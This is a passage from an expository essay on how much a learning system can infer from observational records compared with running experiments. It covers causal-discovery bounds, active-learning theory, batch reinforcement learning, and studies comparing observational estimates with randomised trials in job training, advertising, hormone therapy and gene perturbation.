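So it is enough for each pair to go through each kind of test once. With 16 variables, we can arrange this by numbering them from 0 to 15 in binary (0000 to 1111). The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one of the four experiments randomises exactly one of the two variables. For example, with numbers 5 (0101) and 7 (0111), the third experiment randomises only number 7, and the first randomises neither.

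All four experiments randomise number 15 (1111), so its own causes never show. A fifth experiment, in which researchers only observe, reveals them. In general, log2(N) + 1 experiments are enough for N variables, rounding the logarithm down if N isn't a power of two, and Eberhardt and colleagues prove that no scheme can do better in the worst case. If researchers can randomise only one variable at a time, they may need N − 1 experiments. That is 15 instead of 5 for 16 variables, and 999 instead of 10 for 1,000. If they can randomise up to four of the 16 at once, the number is seven.

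These are still the standard bounds, and *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes them as foundational. But they require strong assumptions. There must be no hidden common causes, selection bias or feedback loops, the correlations must reflect the graph exactly, and every subject must have the same graph. *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo and Shiragur, 2023) makes similar assumptions for later algorithms of this kind, including that interventions fully fix their targets and that samples are unlimited.

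Laboratory experiments rarely meet all of these conditions. A biologist who measures 16 genes leaves out thousands of others that may affect several of the 16. If suppressing a gene kills some of the cells, the survivors are a biased sample. Eberhardt and colleagues themselves note that suppressing a gene is not the same as randomising its activity. Genes also often regulate each other in loops.

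Loops make this much harder. If ten variables all affect each other, directly or indirectly, then in the worst case researchers need at least ten experiments, and at least one must set nine of the variables at once. Setting them one at a time may never reveal the graph. Xu and Zhang (2025) start from this earlier result in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* and show that hidden common causes can increase both the number of experiments and the number of variables that must be set at once. Even with all the experiments in their scheme, they can't detect a hidden common cause of two variables that each directly affect the other. One of their examples of a loop is global warming, which thaws permafrost and so releases more greenhouse gases, and nobody can randomise those variables.

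On the other hand, the worst case may be unusual. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies interventions on single variables picked at random. Under its simplest assumptions, intervening at either end of an arrow is enough to recover its direction, and interventions on other causes of the same effect can help too. Dense graphs have so many of these other causes that the expected share of arrows with unrecovered directions shrinks towards zero as the graph grows. With 1,000 variables, half of the possible arrows present and interventions on half of the variables, this share is at most about 0.2%. In graphs with a few highly connected hubs, which look more like real gene networks, the expected share is at most (1 − p)², where p is the share of variables that get an intervention, so the limit is 25% if p is a half.

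These results allow for hidden common causes but not for causal loops, and they require every relevant intervention to have a detectable effect. They also assume that researchers find the best possible ordering of the variables, which no known fast algorithm can always do. Intervening on half of 1,000 variables would still take about 500 experiments.

Learning only a few of the arrows' directions may save fewer interventions than one would hope. Choo and Shiragur found graphs in which a single intervention would reveal the direction of every arrow of interest if we knew which variable to pick. Without that knowledge, any search procedure may need enough interventions to touch all of those arrows.

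### Three frames of a falling apple

Perhaps a sufficiently intelligent system would need far less data than a human scientist. Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is a well-known statement of this view. In the story, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern of about four million bits, and a world full of Einsteins spends ten years analysing it. The pattern turns out to be a picture of another universe, and after two more pictures people have worked out much of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would come up with general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

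He hedges this claim by saying that the superintelligence would have general relativity "as a hypothesis", perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. He also accepts that one more bit of data can't, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that data with no correlation to a quantity carry no information about it. But he thinks these limits are far above anything human scientists have reached.

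In 2023 titotal, a blogger with a PhD in computational physics, wrote a detailed reply, taking the passage to mean that the superintelligence would find these theories likely, and not merely think of them. On that reading the claim fails, because a webcam can't isolate gravity. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. If both apples fall side by side, they don't visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence *against* the idea that masses attract. Newton's explanation requires an extremely heavy object somewhere off screen, and it would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. To measure the attraction between two objects in a room, Henry Cavendish needed a special balance,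 a 160 kg ball and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

titotal also plays a trick on the reader. The post shows a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites us to think about how a superintelligence might deduce general relativity from them. Both pictures turn out to be computer-generated, by code that includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

The two writers probably disagree less than it seems. The accelerating spaceship is close to Einstein's starting point, the thought that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. So general relativity is a reasonable hypothesis to form after watching an apple fall, but webcam footage of the fall wouldn't be evidence for it, since the apple would look the same if Newton were right.

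titotal concludes that an AI couldn't find the laws of physics "without the actual experiments", which goes a little too far. The evidence for general relativity that the post cites is a slow drift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun during an eclipse. Nobody intervened on Mercury. Astronomers pointed good instruments at the right part of the sky, and a system with their records could have used them without doing anything itself. A passive learner can get a long way if rival theories happen to predict different things in its data.

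Yudkowsky's story fits this too. After ten years of thought, an entire planet still has two rival theories of the first picture, and the first 128 bits of the second picture rule one out. Much later, the humans get onto the aliens' internet and read their physics papers, so they learn from experiments the aliens ran.

### What thinking can and can't settle

Most people don't know that 2^31 − 1 is prime, but they could work it out without new data because the answer follows from arithmetic they already know. More arithmetic can't establish whether the additive causes the illness, because the answer doesn't follow from the survey. Bengio and his co-authors make the same distinction between error that more computing power can reduce and uncertainty that only more data can reduce.

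A single question often involves both kinds of uncertainty. A system that has read the two trials linking the additive to the illness through the blood chemical, but hasn't yet combined their results, is uncertain because it hasn't thought enough. It can be hard to know in advance how much uncertainty more thinking would remove, and a very capable system might well find that it removes a surprising amount.

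Thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed. With 16 variables that are all connected to each other, observation leaves about 21 trillion possible graphs, or 44 bits of uncertainty. A good plan cuts the number of interventions needed in the worst case from fifteen to four.

A simulation can't replace the experiment, because somebody has to specify what the additive does before the simulation can run. Suppose the city builds a computer model with a million virtual inhabitants and feeds all of them the additive. If the programmers use the harm model, 90% of the inhabitants fall ill, and if they use the gene model, 50% do. If the program picks one of the three models at random for each inhabitant, the figure is 63%, which is the estimate they started with. The result depends on the programmers' beliefs and a random number generator, neither of which changes with the additive's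 true effect. The simulation's expected information gain about the three models is therefore zero, the same as for another survey record.

A system that treated such results as data would be worse off than before, because its own assumption would make it more confident without any new evidence. For example, it might simulate ten volunteers under the harm model, see nine fall ill, and raise its probability for that model to 95%.

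Simulations are useful when we know the rules but not what follows from them. Engineers can test a bridge in software without building it because earlier experiments on steel established the equations. If the equations leave out something important, such as a kind of vibration that nobody has measured, a faster computer won't reveal it. Simulated outcomes also help people choose between real experiments, and the expected gains in the table above were calculated this way. A system that never experiments could do the same calculation and find that ten volunteers would provide an expected 0.69 bits, while more thinking about the survey would provide none.

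## How much faster does a learner that chooses its own data learn?

No number of survey records could show whether the additive causes the illness. But many other scientific questions can be answered from records alone, given enough of them. On those questions a passive learner loses only speed, and the loss ranges from almost nothing to a factor of a million or more, depending on the problem.

### Finding a threshold

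Suppose a toxicologist wants to find the dose at which a compound starts to kill cells in a dish. Doses run from 0 to 1. Below some threshold all the cells survive, and above it they all die. A passive learner gets the results of tests at random doses. After 1,000 tests, the nearest tested dose on either side of the threshold is about 0.001 away on average. Reducing the error to ε takes about 1/ε tests.

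An active learner can start at 0.5. If the cells die, the threshold must be lower, so it tries 0.25 next. Each test halves the remaining range, and ten tests narrow it to 1/1,024. Reaching an error of ε takes about log2(1/ε) tests, so for an error of one in a million the active learner needs 20 tests and the passive learner about a million. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, calls this the canonical example of what active learning can gain.

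Most random tests are wasted because we could have predicted their results. After 100 of them, the threshold must lie in a gap about 0.02 wide, so about 98% of further tests fall outside the gap and add nothing. Each step of the binary search has two equally likely results, so it provides a full bit of information. Planning all the doses in advance doesn't help much either, since an evenly spaced grid needs 999 doses to narrow the range to 0.001. Binary search needs far fewer because it chooses each dose based on earlier results.

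### Where the advantage shrinks

Now suppose the compound has no effect except in a narrow window of doses, 0.001 wide, where it cures the cells. A failed test at 0.5 doesn't show whether the window is higher or lower, so binary search has nothing to work with. In the worst case the learner has to try about 1,000 doses even if it chooses every one of them. (Once a test hits the window, binary search quickly finds the edges.)

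A learner's speed can also depend on whether it picks from existing examples or makes up new ones. Suppose 1,000 mixtures of two drugs form a small circle when plotted by the dose of each drug. A straight line separates toxic mixtures from safe ones, and only one of the 1,000 is on the toxic side. A learner that can test only those 1,000 may have to test nearly all of them to find the toxic one, because each safe result rules out only one candidate. A learner that can test any mixture needs only about ten tests. Far from the circle, the line has roughly half of the plane on each side, so one test there shows which half of the circle contains the toxic mixture.

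Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare these cases. For an error of 0.001, and ignoring constant factors, their results come to this:

| What the learner has to find | Examples arrive at random | Learner picks from existing examples | Learner makes up its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| A straight line in a plane | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
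| A window of doses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A learner trained on existing records that chooses which papers to read next is in the middle column. It can move to the last column only if someone runs new experiments.

When there is no noise, picking from existing examples (the middle column) brings an exponential saving if and only if the "star number" is finite. Wang and Dughmi take this rule from work by Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang. The star number is the largest number of examples any one of which could be the sole exception to some pattern. It is two for thresholds, because moving the threshold slightly can change only the nearest result on either side. For windows and for lines in a plane, it is infinite. Most of the rules a scientist might want to learn are probably more complicated than a threshold.

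Noise reduces the advantage further. If one test in ten gives the wrong result, a ten-step binary search has only a 35% chance of avoiding any error. Running each test five times and taking the majority result raises that chance to 92% and the number of tests to 50, which is still far fewer than 1,000. But real cells don't all die at the same dose, so tests are noisiest and may be little better than a coin toss close to the threshold, where they would otherwise be most informative.

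According to Zhu, exponential savings usually require simple rules and little noise, and a classical lower bound shows no improvement when noise is high. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, likewise describe the benefit as "little to no improvement" for some problems. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, has since proved that choosing data helps to some extent for every class of rules, even if no rule in the class fits the data perfectly. It multiplies the main term in the number of labels by a factor proportional to the best rule's error rate, so the saving is five times as large when that rule is wrong 2% of the time as when it is wrong 10%. This is consistent with the older lower bound because, at a fixed error rate, the saving is a fixed factor that doesn't grow as we demand more accuracy.

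One of Zhu's own results gets around the noise by letting the learner answer "don't know" for a slightly smaller penalty than guessing. The learner can then make exponential savings in labels without any assumption of low noise, because it no longer has to request labels for cases where the answer is nearly random.

### Working out a machine by asking it questions

For some problems, a learner that gets only random examples may have no efficient method. The standard case is learning a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. The machine reads a string of symbols one by one, moves from state to state by fixed rules, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. One example is an electronic door lock that opens after certain sequences of buttons.

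Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can work out such a machine efficiently using only two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the machine accepts a particular string. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the learner is given a string on which the two machines differ.

In Angluin's method, the learner tells states apart by experiment. If pressing 3 opens the lock after "12" but not after "21", then "12" and "21" must have led to different states. The learner collects such differences in a table, proposes the smallest machine that fits, and uses each counterexample to discover at least one more state. A lock with 50 states therefore takes at most 50 proposals. In practice, the learner can replace the equivalence queries with checks against random examples and still end up with a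 machine that is almost always right.

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that random examples alone are not enough for any efficient algorithm if certain cryptographic problems are hard. According to *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021), these problems are breaking RSA encryption, factoring Blum integers (products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4) and detecting quadratic residues. An efficient factoring algorithm would solve all three.

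The proof uses the fact that anyone can encrypt a message in public-key encryption. An attacker can therefore produce any number of encrypted bits with their correct decryptions. If a learner could turn those examples into a rule that decrypts new messages, it would have broken the encryption. Kearns and Valiant showed that a finite automaton can carry out such a rule if the examples spell out enough of the calculation. Learning automata from examples is therefore at least as hard as breaking the encryption.

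A moderate number of random examples contains enough information here for a learner with unlimited computing time to find a good approximation to the machine. The membership queries replace computation, which is the reverse of the hope that enough computation could replace experiments.

Such results need a fairly strong cryptographic assumption, that certain problems are hard on average and not just in the worst case, as Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. In late 2026 this assumption is in some doubt. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the time needed to factor a number N grows more slowly than any fixed power of N. In November Google's Cogentic system proved a better bound, according to *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal,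 2026). Neither algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the number of digits, and only an algorithm that does would refute the assumption.

Rumours spread that AI companies had broken RSA. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, called those claims false and reported that the papers Anthropic had just released were about lattices, a different area of mathematics. But on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not published the details, so it is unclear whether factoring is affected, and nobody has publicly refuted the assumption.

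If factoring turned out to be easy, Kearns and Valiant's proof would rest on a false assumption, but we still wouldn't have an efficient way to learn automata from random examples. There are other reasons to doubt that one exists. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* cites a proof that such a method would give an efficient way to show that random logic formulas have no solution, which many computer scientists think is impossible.

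Angluin and Michael Kharitonov constructed a class of rules that no efficient learner can learn even with membership queries, again assuming that factoring is hard. *Quantum versus Classical Learnability* explains that they used an encryption system that stays secure even if the attacker can have messages of their choice decrypted.

### Long sequences of choices

The losses are largest when reaching an informative situation takes many correct choices in a row. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies a system with S possible states. In each state, a decision maker picks one of A actions, which leads to a reward and a new state, and an episode ends after H steps. The learner gets a log of episodes and must find a policy (a rule for picking actions) whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

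A "logging policy" generates the log, and someone has to choose it before any data come in. Xiao and colleagues have in mind fields such as healthcare, where the people responsible may want to approve the whole plan in advance. They show that even with the best logging policy, the number of episodes needed in the worst case is of the order of

A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

A hypothetical chemical synthesis shows where this comes from. It has 20 stages, with a choice of two reagents at each. A wrong reagent ruins the batch, so only 20 right choices in a row produce the final compound, which might be a useful drug or might be harmful. The synthesis has two actions (A = 2), 20 steps (H = 20) and 21 states (S = 21), which are the 20 stages and "ruined". Adding states would not change the bound.

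If the logging policy tosses a coin at every stage, half of the batches fail at the first stage, half of the rest fail at the second, and so on. Only one batch in 2^20, about a million, produces the compound. Without such a batch in the log, the learner can't tell whether the compound is worth making. From a log of 1,000 batches, it can typically identify the right reagents for about the first ten stages, and each further stage requires a log twice as long. The factor 1/ε² arises because rewards are noisy, and measuring an average to within ε takes about 1/ε² observations. For ε = 0.1, the learner needs on the order of 100 million batches in total.

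A chemist who learns along the way needs far fewer batches. Each ruined batch shows which reagent to use at that stage next time, so at most 19 batches fail before one reaches the last stage. After that, the chemist can reach the last stage every time and measure the result as often as necessary. In general, the number of episodes an active learner needs grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps.

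Planners can't reliably choose a better logging policy in advance, because which policy is good depends on what the data are supposed to reveal. If they guess that the first reagent is right and pick it 90% of the time, but the second is right at every stage, only one batch in 10^20 will succeed. Xiao and colleagues prove that picking all actions equally often gives the best possible worst-case result.

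They also show that starting from a good policy doesn't help in the worst case. A factory's records may show thousands of runs of a process that is nearly as good as the best one. If a slightly better process requires a long series of different choices, finding it from the records of any fixed policy still takes exponentially many episodes.

When each episode has only one choice (H = 1), the task is called a "bandit" problem, after slot machines. The learner picks one of A actions and sees the reward. The bound for a passive learner is then only A/ε², and an active learner needs about as many episodes in the worst case, because it also has to try each action often enough to compare them. A trial that gives each patient one of two drugs is a bandit problem, so a passive learner can learn about as much from a record of the trial as an active learner could by running it.

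Passive data are adequate even in long problems if they cover every stage directly. A log of experiments that began at each of the 20 stages, with each reagent, would need to cover only 40 combinations. Xiao and colleagues think such data are realistic only with a simulator, but a chemist who can buy the product of stage 15 can come close by starting experiments from it.

Chemists abandon reagents that fail, read each other's results and try the next step, rather than following a coin toss or any other policy fixed in advance. A learner trained on the scientific record therefore benefits from their exploration. Chemistry also has regularities, so a good theory may predict the right reagent at stage 15 from results at other stages, whereas in the worst case the stages have nothing in common. The theorem is therefore more relevant to routes that nobody has followed very far, where there are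 few records and theory gives little guidance.

Xiao and colleagues found that the promising results in tests of learning from logged data almost always used data from a noisy version of a policy that was already close to the best. A system can do well on such tests because someone else has already found a good policy.

### Do agents learn better than tools?

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that agents will outperform "tool AIs", which provide information and leave the acting to people. Part of the argument is economic, since having people approve every step slows things down. Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent, because choosing their own actions helps them learn better.

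One argument is that most data points are predictable and teach a learner little, so it should choose the ones that teach it more. In many environments, the number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially with their length. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably include no successful grips, so a system trained on it would never learn to pick anything up. An agent can try its best guess, improve it and try again, whereas a tool AI cannot improve itself this way. Data from human experts also have gaps, because experts avoid the stupidest mistakes and so the data don't show what happens after them.

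Gwern also offers a proof, which the essay calls trivial, that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions. This is true, but it doesn't show that the best agent is better, since the two could tie. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and that agents may need more data in some cases because learning how to choose also takes data.

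The theorems support parts of this argument. Xiao and colleagues' bound makes the robot-arm example precise, and Hanneke's result confirms that choosing examples always helps at least a little. But an exponential gain is far from universal. Gwern rightly presents the drop from 1/ε to log(1/ε) as a result for a toy problem, and the drop disappears if the threshold becomes a narrow window. The robot-arm example also depends on the movements being random. Gwern makes this point about the board game Go, where a program trained on positions from human games would do much better than one trained on random positions.

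Many of the actions on Gwern's list take place inside the computer, such as deciding which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute and which training examples to use next. A system that never acts on the outside world could do all of these. The Go program AlphaGo, another of Gwern's examples, first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself. It could do that without experimenting on the world because the rules of Go are known, but nobody has a complete set of rules for how cells work.

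The theorems also don't require the learner to carry out its own experiments. They give the number of tests it needs when it can choose each one after seeing earlier results, and that number is the same if a person runs the tests. An experiment adviser could therefore need just as few tests, though it might have to wait many times for people to run them.

Testing in a few large rounds could get most of the saving with much less waiting. In the search for the toxic dose, people could test 31 evenly spaced doses at once, then 31 more within the interval that contains the threshold. That is 62 tests in two rounds, compared with 999 in one round or ten in ten rounds. For the synthesis, they could try all 1,024 combinations for the first ten stages, keep the one that works, and then do the same for the last ten. Checking the results halfway through cuts the number of batches needed to make the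 compound once from about a million to about 2,000.

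## How often do observational estimates agree with experiments?

Methods such as adjustment and instrumental variables give correct causal estimates if their assumptions hold. To see how often the assumptions hold, researchers estimate an effect from observational records alone and compare it with the result of a randomised experiment on the same question. The two results usually agree for carefully designed comparisons between drugs. They have differed greatly for advertising and workplace wellness programmes, and for job training, agreement depends on the comparison group.

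### When participants differ from everyone else

From 2016 to 2018, the University of Illinois ran a trial of a wellness programme among 4,834 of its employees, offering it to a random subset. The health policy blog The Incidental Economist compares the observational and experimental results. Among employees who took part, 7.2% left their jobs, compared with 15.4% of those who didn't, so the programme seems to reduce departures by about eight percentage points. In the randomised comparison, 10.8% of those offered the programme left, compared with 12% of the control group. About 56% of eligible employees took part, so even if this smaller gap were real, it would imply an effect of about two percentage points per participant.

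The people who signed up for the workplace wellness programme had spent less on medical care the year before and gone to the gym more often than those who didn't, according to J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs on health*. NBER's *Illinois Workplace Wellness* reports that the trial's margins of error rule out 84% of previous estimates of such programmes' effects on medical spending and absenteeism.

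Careful analysts adjust for such differences, and in 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested how much that helps. He used data from National Supported Work, a 1970s American programme that gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training. Its organisers had assigned places by lottery, so he could compare 297 men who got the training with 425 who didn't. The training raised their 1978 earnings by an average of $886.

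LaLonde then replaced the control group with comparison groups from two national surveys, as an evaluator without an experiment would have had to do. The resulting estimates were poor, as Imbens and Xu (2024) describe in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. Men in the surveys had earned an average of about $14,000 in one and $19,000 in the other in 1975, while the trainees had earned about $3,000. With the first survey, LaLonde's seven regression models gave estimates of the training's effect ranging from a loss of $8,870 to a gain of $1,714. A model's fit to the data was a poor guide to how accurate its estimate was.

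Imbens and Xu also reran the comparison with modern methods, including several based on machine learning. They focused on 185 trained men whose earnings were known for two earlier years. For these men, the experimental estimate of the effect on earnings is $1,794. With the first survey, every method that adjusted for the men's backgrounds produced a positive estimate, and several came close to $1,794. With the second survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420.

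When Imbens and Xu restricted the samples to men who resembled each other, the methods agreed much more closely. With the first survey, the estimates clustered around the experimental result. With the second, they all showed a loss, while the experiment showed a gain of $306 for the same men, though neither figure is precise enough to rule out the other. So agreement among methods is not much evidence that they are right, because they can all share the same bias.

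A placebo test can sometimes reveal such a bias by applying the same method to an outcome that the treatment can't have affected, here the men's earnings in 1975, before the training began. With both surveys, every method produced a substantial negative estimate of the training's effect on those earlier earnings. That includes the survey that had produced good estimates for 1978, a success that Imbens and Xu worry gave researchers "a false sense of confidence". The test is a little harsh because it has to leave 1975 earnings out of the adjustment, while the main analysis includes them. But with LaLonde's original, larger sample of men, most of the modern estimates are negative, which is wrong.

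These analyses adjusted for only ten facts about each man. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, had over 5,000 facts per person. They studied 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, typically with about seven million users, in which a random control group couldn't see the ad. Then they ignored the control groups and compared eligible users who saw the ad with eligible users who didn't, perhaps because they were offline or another advertiser had placed a higher bid. To make the two groups comparable, they tried a traditional matching method and a newer method, double machine learning.

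The table shows the median "lift", which is the increase in an outcome among people who saw the ad. A lift of 5% in purchases means 105 purchases where there would have been 100 without the ad.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
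| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The experiments measured 1,673 outcomes, and for about three quarters of them even the machine-learning estimate differed significantly from the experimental one. Adjustment usually brought the estimate closer to the experimental result than a raw comparison did. But Facebook picks the audience for an ad through auctions, using information that advertising platforms typically don't keep, and no method can adjust for information that wasn't logged. Gordon and colleagues think this is more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". If they are right, a much more intelligent system with the same log would also get the answers wrong.

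### Comparing the right patients

Perhaps the best-known disagreement between observational studies and trials in medicine is about hormone replacement therapy, which relieves the symptoms of menopause. Observational studies had suggested that it also protects the heart. When researchers pooled them in 1998, women taking combined hormones had about a third less coronary heart disease (a relative risk of 0.66), according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*. But in 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial in which more than 16,000 women took either combined hormones or a placebo, found 29% more heart disease among those on hormones.

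Timing seems to explain a good part of the disagreement between observational studies and experiments on hormones, though the women who chose hormones may also have been healthier to begin with. *Point*, an article on study design in epidemiology, explains that hormones raised the risk of a heart attack in the first years of use and that the relative risk fell afterwards. The observational studies had enrolled women who were already taking hormones, most of whom were past those first years.

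An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose 1,000 women start taking a pill and 1,000 similar women don't. Each group includes 100 women with weak hearts. In an ordinary year, 10% of the women with weak hearts have a heart attack, and none of the others do. The pill raises that 10% to 50% in the first year and has no effect after that. A study that begins in the second year, and enrols only women who haven't had an attack, includes 50 women with weak hearts among 950 users and 90 among 990 non-users. Over the next year it records 5 attacks among the users (0.53%) and 9 among the non-users (0.91%). The pill seems to cut heart attacks by over 40%, even though it raised them in the first year and had no effect in the second.

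The Women's Health Initiative also followed women who had decided for themselves whether to take hormones. When researchers accounted for how long each woman had already been taking them, the results for heart disease were consistent with the trial. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* covers 26 trials and 47 observational studies, and finds that the women in the trials were older and had more underlying diseases than those in the observational studies. It also finds that the effects depend on when a woman starts the therapy.

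Researchers can avoid the timing problem by following patients from the day they first take a drug, as in a trial. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* presents such "new-user" designs as ways to emulate a target trial. Researchers write down the trial they would ideally run, then look for its closest equivalent in the records.

*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, by Wang and Schneeweiss, reports the largest planned test of this approach, RCT-DUPLICATE. The team emulated 32 drug trials with American insurance claims, matching patients on more than 100 characteristics and registering each plan before comparing outcomes. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, patients on the drug had heart problems at 0.87 times the rate of patients on a placebo (a hazard ratio of 0.87). Before matching, the claims gave a ratio of 0.57, which would have made the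 drug's benefit look about three times as large as it was. After matching, they gave 0.82.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, later collected 106 pairs of trials and emulations from 49 studies, including the RCT-DUPLICATE ones. Both projects also looked separately at emulations that followed the trial's design closely:

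| Pairs of trial and emulation | Correlation between the two estimates | Pairs with no significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all 32 | 0.82 | 75% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, 16 close emulations | 0.93 | 88% |
| 2026 review, all 106 | 0.58 | 79% |
| 2026 review, 62 close emulations | 0.83 | 87% |

The figures in the last column can overstate agreement, because an imprecise estimate can count as agreeing with the trial. In a trial on kidney disease, the treatment cut the rate of bad outcomes by 39%. The emulation counts as agreeing, although it estimated a cut of 20% and was too imprecise to rule out an increase of 26%.

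The RCT-DUPLICATE team also picked trials that claims data seemed able to reproduce, and after seeing the results, they decided which emulations were close. But they produced their estimates for two of the trials before those trials' results were public, and both results agreed with the estimates. Some of the mismatch between trials and emulations is probably chance, since even two trials of the same blood thinner with almost identical designs gave hazard ratios of 0.68 and 1.12.

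Among the 16 looser emulations in RCT-DUPLICATE, the correlation was only 0.53. For example, IMPACT, a trial of inhaler treatments for chronic lung disease, found a hazard ratio of 0.85, while the claims data gave 1.13. Patients in IMPACT had to stop their usual medication when the trial began, which may cause flare-ups by itself. Few patients do that in ordinary care, so the trial and the claims analysis measured partly different effects. *Design differences explain variation in results*, a follow-up study cited by Wang, Tang and colleagues, found that three features explained much of the disagreement in RCT-DUPLICATE: stopping usual medication when the trial began, starting treatment in hospital, where claims don't record it, and using drugs that took a long time to work.

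Less selective comparisons of drug studies show worse agreement. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* covers 29 earlier reviews. Observational estimates were close to those from trials on average, with a median ratio of 0.92, but in 43% of cases the difference met the study's definition of "extreme".

### When experimental data don't help

All these comparisons used the experiment as the standard and tested whether observation could match it. Gene researchers can also test whether a learning method does better when it has data from interventions as well as observations. It should, because interventions can distinguish causal graphs that observations alone can't.

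*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used data from two human cell lines. Biologists had used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to turn down 622 genes in one line and 383 in the other, one gene per cell, and had measured the activity of the other genes. Each dataset covers more than 160,000 cells, including about 11,000 in which they had turned down no genes, and these unaltered cells provided the observational data.

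Each method had to produce a list of which genes affect which. Nobody knows the correct list, so Chevalley and colleagues graded the methods' lists partly against databases of known interactions and partly against experimental cells they had held back. If a method lists gene A as affecting gene B, turning down A should change the activity of B.

Methods given data from interventions did no better overall than methods given only observations. The cleanest comparison is between GES, which searches for the best-scoring graph using only observations, and GIES, which extends GES to use interventions too. GIES ranked below GES on both cell lines, and last on one of them. Two of the strongest performers don't come from causal theory. One of them, GRNBoost, predicts each gene's activity from the activity of the others. DCDI-G, which used interventions, was an exception. It ranked second on one cell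 line and third on the other, and it improved on the first as the number of interventions rose.

The theory is correct, but cells violate most of the conditions it assumes. Genes regulate each other in loops, which most of these methods can't represent. The samples also include cells at different stages of growth, and growth stage can act as a hidden common cause. Most of the methods couldn't handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues divided the genes into groups and ran the methods on each group separately. This creates new hidden common causes, since a gene in one group may affect several genes in another. The strength of the intervention may also vary from cell to cell.

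Better methods can recover some of the loss. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest the benchmark's makers held that year for methods that use the interventions more fully. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (November 2026) notes that practical methods built for the benchmark have outperformed the older ones based on causal theory.

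A related task is to predict how a cell will respond to turning down two genes at once, or a single gene that nobody has turned down before. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models, including five foundation models, which first learn from very large collections of cell data. None beat deliberately simple methods.

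One simple baseline in *Systema*, another comparison from 2025, ignores which gene was changed and predicts the average over all the cells in which any gene was changed. Across ten datasets, baselines of this kind did about as well as three established models. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found a simple baseline that beat the best deep-learning models, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported a similar result on four datasets.

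*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review from April 2026, points to newer benchmarks on which foundation models do better by other measures, and says "the jury is still out". If most interventions disturb a cell in much the same way, an average will score well on some measures, but a biologist usually cares about what is special about one gene.

The difficulty here is generalizing from the genes that people have tested to the ones they haven't. Confounding is probably not the main obstacle, because there are plenty of interventions to learn from. A learner trained on records would also have trouble generalizing to any intervention missing from those records.

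### Which estimates are the wrong ones?

Observational estimates tend to be right when the records contain whatever decided who got the treatment. In an example from Imbens and Xu, researchers studied how the size of a lottery prize affected the later earnings of players in Massachusetts. Chance plays a large part in who wins how much, and the researchers also had each player's earnings for the previous six years, which probably captured most of the remaining differences. Their estimates passed the placebo test easily. Facebook's 5,000 facts per person were less useful than those six years of earnings because they left out the details of the auctions.

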